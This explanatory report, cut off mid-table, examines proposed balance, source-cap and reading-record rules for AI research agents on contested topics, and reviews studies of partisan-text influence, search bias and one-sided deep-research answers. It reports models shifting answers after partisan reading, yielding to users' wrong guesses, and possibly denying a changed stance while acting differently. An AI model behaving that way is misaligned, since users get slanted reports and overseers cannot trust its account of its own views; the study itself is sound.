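# Rules on what AI research agents read about contested topics: balance, source caps and reading records

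## How does a research agent study a contested topic, and what rules could govern its reading?

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, opens documents, takes notes and writes a report with little human direction. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer one. People use them for market analyses and policy briefs, and therefore also to study contested questions, on which informed people disagree because their values differ, the evidence is unsettled, or both. Gun control in the United States is a familiar example.

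On a contested topic, what an agent reads may bias what it writes. Three kinds of rule could guard against that. A balance rule would require the agent to read or present material from more than one side. A source cap would limit how much of its reading comes from any one source. A reading record would list what the agent searched for, found, opened and read. Whether any of these should be compulsory depends partly on how the agents work, so this section follows one request from beginning to end.

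### From the request to the report

Agents from different makers will handle a request for a report on gun control in much the same way. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, describes them as converging on a single loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize. Retrieval is the step that finds and ranks documents and passes some of them to the model. In the older and simpler method, retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a fixed collection and gives the model the best passages to answer from. An agent searches repeatedly, and what it finds in one round shapes what it looks for in the next, so a slant in the first round can grow.

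Slant can enter before any search begins. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's guide to deep research, an intermediate model first asks the user clarifying questions and then rewrites the request as a longer, more detailed prompt. "Gun control" might become "policies to reduce gun violence" or "restrictions on gun ownership", which lead to different literatures. The guide's sample instructions for rewriting also call for original papers over survey papers and secondary summaries on scientific questions. That preference is odd for guns, because RAND (2026), an American research organization, drew on 207 studies for the latest edition of its review of gun laws. An agent that followed the sample instruction strictly would pass over the review and pick from among those studies.

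Next the agent breaks the request into sub-questions. In *Deep Research*, a survey of the field, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish plans that fix every sub-question at the outset from plans that write each one in light of the last answer. They also describe tree-shaped plans, which explore several branches and drop some. Any plan can leave out important questions. When Smart, Morral and Schell (2021) asked experts to judge gun laws in *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, they used ten outcomes. Four were kinds of gun death, and the other six included legal defensive use, hunting and sport shooting, privacy, and the right to bear arms. An agent that plans to research only deaths already favors one side before it reads anything. Planning in steps adds another weakness, because early findings influence later questions. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes an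 agent that scores the quality of sources and records disagreements between them, but acknowledges that the agent cannot fully prevent bias from early search results. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a guide for developers, describes an option that lets the user revise the plan before the agent runs it. This helps if the user notices what is missing, but a partisan user may remove even more.

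The agent then writes search queries, and their wording can affect what it finds. "Gun safety laws" and "gun rights restrictions" refer to much the same laws, but supporters use the first phrase and opponents use the second. Some search tools match exact words and others match meaning. Shi and colleagues explain that commercial web search also considers a page's authority and freshness. A partisan phrase will tend to bring up pages that use it, especially when the tool matches exact words. Developers can test for one-sided queries. *AgentDisCo* (2026) includes a ten-point scale for the diversity of an agent's plans and queries, and one criterion is whether they explore different standpoints. Its examples are the user's, the expert's, the policy view and the market view, so an agent researching guns could score well without making any query that a gun owner would use.

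A search returns a ranked list with a title, address and short snippet for each result, and the agent uses these to decide which pages to open. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways this goes wrong. An agent may rely on the snippets without opening the pages, or it may stop too early. It cannot open some pages because the link is dead or the site blocks automated visitors. Paywalls have a similar effect. If a law's academic critics publish behind paywalls while an advocacy group gives its briefings away, the agent will read the briefings.

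When an agent opens a page, the text goes into its context, which is all the text the model can use when it answers, including everything it has read in the session. Often only part of the page is included. OpenAI's web search guide describes low, medium and high settings for how much web text reaches the model, and many systems also select passages or summarize them to save room. A filter that scores passages for relevance to "do background checks work?" will keep the sentence with the estimate and may drop the one about its margin of error. Text in the context could also cause a stance shift, which is a change in a model's answer or action on a question after it has read something.

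A research agent may write its report from notes rather than from the documents themselves. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which a coordinating agent hands out tasks, each with a search query and a description of what to look for. Reader agents extract that information from the documents, an aggregator condenses the extracts into a "mini-report", and a writer produces the final text from the mini-reports. If the coordinating agent tells the readers to look for evidence that permit laws save lives, they will bring back that evidence, and the writer can't know what else was in the documents.

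Yu and colleagues warn of two faults at the writing stage. The agent may ignore contradictions between sources and rely on whichever it read early or saw most prominently. It may also fill a gap in its evidence with what the model learned in training, which introduces views that came from none of the documents. The agent adds citations last. According to OpenAI's guide, inline citations show only the most relevant references, while a separate field lists every address the model consulted, often more than the citations show.

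### The model, its reading and its report

Yu and colleagues write the whole process as a formula, *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), in which a model *f* takes a question *q* and a pool of evidence *D* and produces a report *r*. The formula separates the model, the question and the evidence, which people tend to conflate when they complain about biased AI.

The model's own stance is a property of *f*, and is the answer the model gives when *D* is empty. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), a test of how arguments sway models, calls this answer the baseline and compares it with the model's answers after it has read arguments from one side only, arguments in a three-to-one mix, or equal numbers from each side. The slant of the reading is a property of *D*, and anyone with the documents can measure it without running the model. The slant of the report is a property of *r*, and lies in what the text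 includes, omits or stresses.

The documents read (*D*), the model (*f*) and the report (*r*) can each be biased when the others are not. An agent may read equal amounts of gun-rights and gun-control material and still write a one-sided report, because the model was already biased toward that side. It may also read only gun-rights authors and write a fair report, if the user asked what gun-rights authors believe. *D* depends partly on *f*, since the model words the searches and picks the pages, but none of the three kinds of rule changes the model. A source cap limits only *D*, a reading record describes *D*, and a balance rule may apply to *D* or *r*, depending on its wording.

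### Disputes about values and disputes about facts

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, distinguish questions that depend on values, such as "Do you favor carbon taxes?", from questions that don't, such as "Is climate change occurring?" Triedman and Shmatikov make the same distinction by limiting their test to issues that are "a matter of opinion".

Gun control involves both kinds of dispute. Whether a permit law lowers the homicide rate is a factual question. How much inconvenience to lawful owners a given fall in homicides would justify is a question of values, which no study will answer. Much of the disagreement is about facts, though people on each side often think it is mostly about values. Smart and colleagues divided their 173 experts into a permissive and a restrictive camp and found that the two disagreed even about the direction of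 some effects. The typical permissive expert expected carrying without a permit to reduce gun homicides, while the typical restrictive expert expected it to increase them. Courthouse News quoted Morral making a similar point about the survey's first edition. Both camps overwhelmingly favored policies they believed would reduce gun homicides and suicides, but they disagreed about which policies those were. RAND's *In Search of Common Ground* concludes that better research can help if experts share objectives but disagree about effects.

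Some of the factual questions are also more settled than others. In its latest review, RAND reports more confidence than before that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides, but says many other areas still lack rigorous research.

Giving each side an equal hearing suits a clash of values, which evidence cannot settle. On a factual question, it can produce false balance, where two sides appear equally supported although the evidence favors one. A single rule for "gun control" would therefore be too blunt. The rule would have to apply to each sub-question separately, and somebody would have to sort the sub-questions into values and facts. Partisans will dispute that sorting too.

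### Three rules, in a form one could test

A balance rule requires an agent to read or present material from more than one side, in set or justified proportions. A rule about reading might require each side to supply at least 40% (an illustrative figure) of the partisan words in the agent's context on each sub-question. To check this, two people who have not seen the report would label each document as for, against or neither, and count the words on each side. A rule about the report would apply the same count to the finished text or ask readers to judge it. Stray and colleagues propose a standard based on readers' approval. It considers only responses that could not be changed to raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and selects the one that the two sides approve of most equally. This standard applies only to the response, so an agent could meet it after reading one document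 or none.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all hold at once. Requiring balanced reading is a demand for neutral procedure, while the approval test is closer to a demand for neutral effects. Whoever drafts a rule should say which kind of neutrality it is meant to achieve.

A rule must also set the proportions. Equal shares are easy to count. Due weight, which gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, fits factual questions far better but is much harder to check, because someone must first say what the reliable sources support. An agent could combine the two by reading the best work on each side in equal amounts and then reporting, with due weight, that one side's work is weak. All of these approaches need a list of sides. Stray and colleagues get theirs from a standard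 survey question on each issue, with people for and against. This is workable but has no obvious place for someone who supports background checks and opposes bans.

A source cap limits the share of an agent's reading that may come from one source, and it has to specify how that share is measured. Suppose an agent reads nine articles of 2,000 words from nine publishers and one book of 80,000 words, the length at which Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut off the texts they gave to models in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. The book is 10% of the reading by document count but about 82% by word count. If the agent instead reads twenty press releases, all from one gun-rights group, each is only 5% of the documents, so only a cap on publishers would catch them. The count should cover the words that entered the agent's context, which may be far fewer than the words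 on the page. It has to wait until the agent is ready to write, because the first document is always 100% of the reading so far. Existing controls are cruder. OpenAI lets developers allow or block up to 100 web domains, but this doesn't limit the share of reading that comes from an allowed domain.

A reading record is a log of what an agent searched for and read. A list of citations is no substitute, because documents the agent read but didn't cite may have shaped the report as much as those it cited. A full record would hold each query, the ranked results, the pages the agent opened and their order, and the passages that reached the model. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that Tongyi Deep Research, a publicly available agent, exposes its queries, retrieved pages and intermediate summaries, while Gemini Deep Research gives only summarized content and the addresses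 it visited. Addresses alone are a weak record, because pages change. A fair test of a record is whether an outsider could rebuild the model's context from it. Without a record like this, nobody outside the company could check whether the agent followed a source cap or a balance rule for reading.

### Why not judge only the report?

The user sees the report, and if it is fair and accurate, it is hard to say what harm a lopsided reading list has done. A rule about results also leaves developers free to find the cheapest way to meet it. Rules about reading, moreover, can lower the quality of what an agent reads. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so pursuing neutrality can mean taking in worse material. They also describe an alternative in which no single system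 has to be neutral, as long as the systems people use differ enough from one another.

Omissions are hard to detect from the report alone. A reader can spot loaded language about gun owners, but won't notice that the agent never opened a relevant study unless they already know the literature. Yu and colleagues criticize outcome-only tests more generally, because a faulty process can produce a correct answer, and a wrong answer reveals little about where the process failed. Contested questions make this problem worse because their value-laden parts have no correct answer to check the report against. An inspector who has only the text may conclude that it favors one side, but still be unable to tell whether the model, the search engine or the notes were at fault, and each would need a different fix.

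## Does reading long partisan material change what a model says and does?

The main evidence comes from one experiment. In November 2025, Geng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Stanford asked six models 51 political questions, had them read a long political text, and asked the same questions again. Many answers changed, but it is less clear how many changed because of the text, since the researchers left out two controls that would have helped show this.

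### Fifty-one questions, asked twice

For each question, the model had to choose between a statement supporting a policy and one opposing it. The policies included stricter gun laws, legal abortion, a higher minimum wage and a ban on TikTok. Seven of the 14 texts leaned conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and *Mandate for Leadership*, the policy program better known as Project 2025. The other seven leaned progressive, including Karl Marx's *Capital*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. Jiayi Geng's later summary, AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), opens by describing one model as "trained on" such texts, which is misleading. The model had the text, up to 80,000 words of it, in its context when it answered the questions again, and was not retrained.

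The researchers also tested the model's actions by giving it software tools and tasks. Each way of completing a task implied a political position. In one task, the model staffs a border checkpoint and must approve or deny an applicant whose documents are missing. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side the action supported. It scored a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, which seems questionable because the model may only have been following the checkpoint's rules.

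In another version of the experiment, the model worked as a research agent and used Open Deep Research, a publicly available tool, to search the web for material about the text instead of being given the text itself. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that differed the second time.

| Model | Answers changed after reading | Answers changed after research | Actions changed after reading | Actions changed after research |
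|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

Models changed 6.7% to 27.2% of their stated answers after reading, but only 1.7% to 10.8% after research. After researching a title, GPT-5 changed fewer than one of its 51 answers on average.

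GPT-5's positions shifted far more in live argument than after reading. When another model argued against its position on moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, GPT-5 changed its position in up to 72.7% of cases. However, the researchers chose those questions because the models disagreed about them, so this figure is not directly comparable with the one for reading.

Some of the numbers in the table are also uncertain, because the results Geng and colleagues give for each title in an appendix don't always average to the headline figures. GPT-5's changed answers after reading average 10.4% rather than 13.5%, and Grok 4's changed actions after reading average 32.5% rather than 23.3%.

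### Reading a book and researching one

Geng and colleagues attribute the gap between reading and research to what reaches the model's context. They write that research agents often leave out the full text of web pages because of copyright and keep short excerpts and summaries instead. An agent that looks up *The Conservative Mind* may therefore read little of Kirk's prose.

This is plausible, but the two conditions differed in another way. The agent looked for sources about the book, and web pages about a famous political book tend to mention its critics. It may have shifted less because it read less or because it read something fairer, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The experiment also didn't test the task that people actually give research agents. The agent looked up a book by its title instead of writing a report on a topic like gun control, and the experiment didn't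 measure the slant of what it wrote.

The actions don't fit the explanation well. They changed in 9.1% to 25.6% of cases after reading and in 8.1% to 24.7% after research, which is nearly the same. In an account for AIhub, Geng suggests that an agent can deny that its position has changed while making different choices. A less alarming possibility is that the actions were unstable to begin with. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its actions after each of the 14 texts, including those by Machiavelli and Marx. Because the rate varied so little from text to text, the changes probably had little to do with what the model read.

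Grok 4, by contrast, changed 70.3% of its actions after reading Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative* and 10.3% after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Instability alone would not produce a difference that large.

### How many answers would have changed anyway?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question differently the second time even if it has read nothing in between. The obvious control is to ask twice without a book and subtract that change from the change measured after reading one. Geng and colleagues report no such baseline. They also did not give the models a long nonpolitical text, such as a cookbook, to test the effect of length alone.

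Their significance tests don't distinguish systematic shifts from random variation, because they compare the share of changed answers with zero. That share can't be negative, so a little random variation is enough to produce a significant result. Geng wrote for AIhub that these tests show the shifts are "not noise but systematic", but the tests don't support that conclusion.

The research results put a rough limit on how often the models change their answers by chance. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so it can't be changing many more than that by chance, and the roughly 10% it changed after reading must have some other cause. For Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same reasoning gives a much looser limit of about 10%.

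The effect of bulk is more worrying, because almost anything in a model's context seems to affect its later answers. *AMEL* (2026) studied how a run of earlier judgments affects a model's next one. It compared each model's most common answer with and without that history. Using the most common answer removes much of the randomness, yet 15.3% of the answers still differed. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on factual questions fell even when the only added text was the model's own earlier answer.

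In the *AMEL* experiments, the models also drifted toward "no" overall, whether the earlier judgments were positive, negative or neutral. In the political survey, "support" is the progressive answer to the great majority of the 51 questions, so if a long text of any kind makes a model more likely to choose "oppose", the result will look like a conservative shift.

### Changed answers and net movement

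To check for this, one has to separate how many answers changed from where they went. The percentages in the table above count a change in either direction. Geng and colleagues also asked for ratings from 0 (full agreement with the opposing statement) to 100 (full agreement with the supporting one), and scored the movement as

*d* = *s* × (*rating after* − *rating before*),

where *s* is +1 if the model started below 50 and −1 if it started above. A positive score therefore means that the model moved away from its starting side. The next table averages both measures over the seven conservative and the seven progressive texts, for the four models with results by title.

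| Model | Answers changed, conservative texts (%) | Movement, conservative texts (points) | Answers changed, progressive texts (%) | Movement, progressive texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1 | +6.1 | 5.6 | −0.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.5 | +13.6 | 9.3 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4 | +6.2 | 10.6 | +2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 34.2 | +37.4 | 20.2 | −0.2 |

Both measures show an effect after models read conservative texts. The effect on Grok was very large. After reading *Mandate for Leadership*, it changed 26 of its 51 answers and moved an average of 56 points on the scale.

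After reading progressive texts, Grok changed a fifth of its answers, but its average movement was about zero. Perhaps many of those answers were near the midpoint and crossed it at random. Or perhaps its conservative answers moved left while its progressive ones became more strongly progressive, which the formula would count as movements in opposite directions. The published averages are consistent with both explanations. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models had less room to move left because they started out mostly progressive. This explanation fits GPT-5 better than Grok, which began with about 41% of its answers on the conservative side.

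The progressive texts help make up for the missing control, though. If long reading of any kind pushed models toward "oppose", *Capital* should have made Grok look more conservative too, but Grok's average rating barely moved. A general drift toward "oppose" therefore can't explain Grok's 37-point shift, unless the progressive texts happened to cancel the drift almost exactly.

Machiavelli's *The Prince* is the closest to a neutral text on the list. The researchers count it as conservative, but it takes no position on the child tax credit. The four models changed between 9.8% and 15.7% of their answers after reading it, and between 21.5% and 47.1% after reading Kirk. As a crude estimate, Kirk's conservatism might explain the difference, which is between 10 and 31 percentage points depending on the model. On average, web research changed each of these models' answers about as often as reading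 *The Prince* did, or less often. Grok changed 21.6% of its answers after researching Kirk, compared with 15.7% after reading Machiavelli, but across all 14 titles the research results are weak evidence that agents adopt the politics of what they look up.

### Length or content?

Geng and colleagues also varied how much four models read, giving them about 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of a text (a token is a word or part of one). The models generally changed more answers after reading more of a conservative text, but with progressive texts any change came early and further reading added little.

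The choice of texts weakens this result. The study used two conservative and two progressive titles that "exhibit observable changes". The conservative pair was *The Conservative Mind* and *Mandate for Leadership*, both near the top of the list for changed answers. A text picked because its full version affected models is likely to show a growing effect as the dose approaches the full version. Nobody knows whether Burke or Machiavelli would show the same pattern.

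Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text changed the models' answers. They scored every sentence for its similarity in meaning to each survey topic. In one condition they blanked out up to 200 of the most similar sentences, and in another they gave the model only those sentences. They ran this with Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 on six texts and ten topics. Grok changed 90% of its answers after reading the intact conservative texts, and still changed 90% with 200 on-topic sentences blanked out. They conclude that a text's broad framing shifts answers more than anything it says about the topic.

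The numbers support this less well than the paper suggests. A text of 80,000 words has perhaps 4,000 sentences, so blanking out 200 leaves about 95% of it in place. The other half of the test is evidence against it, since ten on-topic sentences by themselves changed 76.7% of Grok's answers, and 50 changed 90%, as many as the whole text. The ten topics can't have been typical either, because no text changed more than 51% of Grok's answers on the full survey. DeepSeek's figures are small and erratic. Blanking out 200 sentences of the progressive texts raised the share of its answers that changed from 10% to 27.8%, which is hard to explain as anything but noise.

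Even a few sentences can change a model's answers. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five open models three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side of each of 30 historical, political or religious disputes. The models answered each question 50 times, and the majority answer counted as the result, which removes most of the randomness. When the arguments came as a plain paragraph and the question was direct, the models switched to the side argued for on 10% to 53% of the questions, depending on the model and on whether it had to answer "yes" or "I agree". On most questions the answer stayed negative or neutral. When the question asked the model to confirm a view with a yes or no, no answers switched to that side.

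More arguments did not reliably persuade models better than fewer, but relevance mattered. When Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from a different dispute, the effect shrank in nearly every setting, and it disappeared in Llama 3.3 70B when the model read a plain paragraph. So the effect depends at least partly on the content of the arguments, and length may matter mainly because a longer text is more likely to include something persuasive.

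### Newer models and neutral passages

Grok 4 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested newer ones, including two versions of GPT-5.6 from July 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 from April. The models read short passages instead of books. Each of the 24 tasks was an everyday choice at work, such as whether to check something once more before going ahead, and the model first read an account of similar work going badly or well.

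The newer models were no less affected by what they read. With nothing to read, Claude Opus 4.7 took the less cautious option about 41% of the time. After bad news it almost never did, and after good news it did so 83% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 50% to under 1% after bad news. The researchers tested these commercial models with extended reasoning turned off, which might have made them more suggestible. But in Qwen3-32B, an open model they tested with and without reasoning, reasoning if anything made the effect larger.

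These tasks aren't political, and an account of things going wrong may be a fair reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues tested topics closer to politics by showing five open models real Reddit posts about housing, energy and working arrangements. Swapping a post for one that took the other side changed the probability of a given choice by 28 to 56 percentage points.

Unlike the book experiment, this one included neutral passages for comparison. On housing and energy, the opinions shifted the models further than a neutral passage on the same topic did. On work, the opinions had no clear effect beyond that of the neutral passage, which raised the preference for remote work by almost eight points on its own. In the book experiment, a shift like that would have counted as the effect of a partisan text.

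### What the reading does not control

Multiple-choice surveys are a poor guide to what a research agent will write in prose. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) studied written answers. They built a collection of 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19 treatments, some of which promoted hydroxychloroquine and other drugs that regulators had not approved. Four older models answered questions with and without passages from the collection. On disputed treatments, the answers' average similarity to the articles was 0.80 without the passages and 0.87 with them, on a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning.

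This result supports only limited conclusions. The standard prompt told the models to use only the passages provided, so a closer resemblance shows that they followed instructions. It doesn't show that they agreed with the passages, because an answer that refuted the claims for hydroxychloroquine would share many words with an article that promoted the drug.

A model's written answers can also lean the opposite way from its source. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about 21,727 American news articles, using only the article in front of them. Depending on the model, between 7.8% and 21.3% of the sentences in the answers either contradicted the article or had no support in it. A classifier labelled 67.5% of these sentences as left-leaning. When the article came from a right-leaning outlet, the figure was still 63.2%.

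The likely explanation is the gap-filling that Yu and colleagues describe, if what the models learned in training is itself slanted. But the classifier is a weakness in the study. Wang and colleagues trained it on whole articles, then used it to label single sentences as left or right, with no neutral option, though many may have had no political content. They compared the result with an even split. A better baseline would have been the share of supported sentences that the same classifier labels left-leaning, which they don't report. The models were also small or old. GPT-4o-Mini, the best of them, produced the fewest unsupported sentences, with much the same slant.

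If the finding holds, an agent that reads only conservative sources could adopt their position and still pad its report with liberal-leaning claims.

### Is a changed answer an error?

A changed answer can also be desirable. People read books partly to change their minds, and a model that gave the same answer whatever it read would be useless for research. Geng ends the AIhub article by leaving open which beliefs should change and which should stay fixed. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, by Du, Kümpel and colleagues, starts from the same difficulty, that a model should sometimes accept a belief a user expresses and sometimes keep to what it already knows.

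The argument that the shift is proper is strongest on questions of value. No study can show that Grok's first answer on reparations was better than its second. Kirk offers general reasons to distrust rapid reform, and someone who finds them convincing should become warier of many specific reforms, including ones Kirk never mentioned. That would also explain why the shift remains when the on-topic sentences are removed.

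On questions of fact, probability theory gives a stricter standard. Take the claim that permit laws reduce gun homicides. After reading a text, the odds a reader gives the claim should be

*new odds* = *old odds* × *P*(*text* | *claim true*) / *P*(*text* | *claim false*).

The fraction measures how much likelier this text would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A gun-rights group would probably publish a book against permit laws in either case, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds should hardly move. The odds should shift only if the book contains something the group could not have written in either case, such as a sound new study. For the same reason, a reader who can predict that a book will shift their views to the right should already have made that shift before reading it.

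By this standard, much of the change in the models' answers looks suspect, because their training data almost certainly already included the arguments of Burke, Marx and Rawls. Grok changed nearly half of its answers after *The Conservative Mind*, a 1953 book that contains no evidence on recent issues such as TikTok. One can reply that having an argument in view is different from having seen it in training, much as a person who read Rawls at college might be moved by reading him again. People do respond this way, but it is less clear that they should.

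There is also direct evidence of error, but only from the five open models. Zheng and colleagues asked them to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so that each task had one right answer. Reviews of the packaging and other irrelevant features more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. A review that praised the wrong product raised its chances of being chosen by 19 percentage points, and one that criticized it raised them by 17, so being mentioned mattered far more than being recommended. In another test, passages about everyday activities made the models more willing to accept false claims about wind power, even though the passages had nothing to do with it.

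A third interpretation is that the model misread the survey task. In the book experiment, the model was instructed to summarize parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document". Having just written a summary in the spirit of Kirk, it may have taken the survey as a request to continue in the same way, with no change in its own view of the policies. A simple test would be to tell the model to give its own assessment, not the author's.

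Telling an error from a proper update is harder. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) draws this distinction for people who talk to chatbots over many sessions. It classes a user's change of mind as revision if new evidence caused it and as drift if the model's repeated nudging did. Human annotators log the new facts in each session to help identify changes with no new fact behind them. The paper found that the models that adapted most readily to users also drifted most, while those that stuck to facts missed real changes of mind.

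The same method would work for a model's own answers. Researchers could write two long texts against permit laws, equal in length and tone, one citing sound studies and the other bad or irrelevant ones. They would add a neutral text and a condition with no text, and repeat each question many times. The wording of each question would have to stay identical throughout. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a preregistered study of whether models echo a user's politics, swapped loaded terms in its questions, and some of these terms carried different assumptions that changed what the question meant.

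If the model is updating properly, the sound studies should change its answers more than the bad ones, the neutral text should not change them, and its answers to questions the studies don't address should stay the same. If the two partisan texts change its answers equally, the shift is an error. Questions of value have no right answer to check against, but researchers can still test whether reading order matters. A model that reads Kirk and then Rawls should end up with roughly the same views as one that reads them in the reverse order.

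The evidence so far probably points to a mixture of proper and improper influence. The experiment with swapped arguments suggests that models respond to content, as they should, but the product reviews show that they also respond to things they should ignore. Research agents would still be a concern if models responded only to content, because even a careful reader who sees only one side's best arguments will lean that way unless they know the selection was one-sided and allow for it. An agent that made this allowance would need a balance rule much less. GPT-5 came closest to this when it changed one answer out of 51 after reading Burke, but it changed 16 after reading *Mandate for Leadership*.

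## How one-sided is the material that agents find and cite?

Tests of AI research agents that are finished products suggest that their answers are often one-sided, and that much of the slant comes from the user's question. The news outlets that AI search tools cite also lean left by most ratings, but the reasons are harder to determine.

### When the user starts with a wrong answer

The best evidence on the separate stages of a search comes from an experiment with invented facts. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked ten models questions such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, which don't exist. For each question they generated a small collection of very short documents. Three were firsthand records that supported the right author, three were later records that named a wrong one, and the rest were irrelevant. The agent had eight steps,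 and in each it could either search by keyword, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or open a document.

Sometimes the user only asked the question, and sometimes they also offered a wrong guess, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The researchers knew which documents contradicted the guess, so when a search went wrong they could tell whether the results included no opposing document, the agent didn't open one that appeared, or it opened one and still answered wrongly.

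The table shows the six models that the wrong guess harmed. Arrows run from the result without the guess to the result with it.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Opposing evidence appeared (%) | Agent opened it (%) | Followed the guess after opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 6 |
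| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 18 |

The two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, went wrong in their searches. When Luna was shown the guess, it put the guessed name into 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and so mostly retrieved documents that supported the guess. People who already hold a belief also search narrowly. Sol never followed the guess after opening a document that opposed it, but it opened one in only a third of cases. Qwen3-Next usually had the opposing evidence in its search results and didn't open it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku generally did open it, but the guess still made them less accurate.

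The guess did not detectably harm Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Xiao and Yu excluded the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

They also tried two instructions on six of the models. Telling the agent to look for evidence against its leading answer recovered 40 of the 42 points Sol had lost and 30 of Luna's 43.5. Telling it to open at least one source for each candidate answer helped those two about half as much. MiniMax became 10 to 13 points less accurate with either instruction, although it opened opposing evidence slightly more often. So counting what an agent opened can be a poor way to judge whether its answer improved.

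The search tool probably exaggerates the problem. It matches words, so a query with the guessed name returns documents about that person even if the agent meant to refute the guess. A web search engine that also matches meaning may skew the results less. Following a hint can also be reasonable, since a correct guess raised Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points. And these questions had right answers, unlike the parts of a dispute over guns that depend on values.

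### What comes first in the results

Ranking can also affect which answer a model adopts. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The researchers changed only the order of the two relevant documents. Putting the one with the wrong answer on top made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt that answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the relevant documents in full, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next.

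The comparison isn't exact, because the searching agents had only three steps and had to choose what to open. Real research agents work under similar constraints, but on a larger scale. Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the cases where it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 cases where it did. MiniMax adopted the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document.

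On the real web, the search engine's ranking determines which site appears first. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked at sites that both AI search tools and ordinary search engines returned for the same query. These sites appeared most often in the top position, which accounted for 23% of their appearances in Bing and 15% in Google.

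### One-sided answers from finished products

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested nine AI products in public use with 303 questions. Four were the ordinary AI search tools of OpenAI, You.com, Perplexity and Microsoft, and five were the deep-research modes of those four companies and Google. Of the questions, 168 were about public debates and came from ProCon, a website that collects arguments on each side. Experts in various fields supplied the rest.

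GPT-5 split each answer into statements, labelled those on debate questions as for, against or neutral, and compared the statements with the text of the sources. From this the researchers computed eight measures:

- One-sided answer: the answer lacks statements for or statements against.
- Overconfident answer: the answer is one-sided and its tone earns the top confidence score.
- Relevant statements: the share of statements that address the question.
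- Uncited sources: the share of listed sources that the answer never cites.
- Unsupported statements: the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.
- Source necessity: the share of listed sources in the smallest set that would support everything the full list supports.
- Citation accuracy: the share of citations whose source does support the statement.
- Citation thoroughness: the share of all the possible correct citations that the answer makes.

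The next table gives the results for August 2025 that bear most on slant, with GPT-5's ordinary search for comparison.

| System | One-sided (%) | Overconfident (%) | Unsupported statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 |
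| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 |

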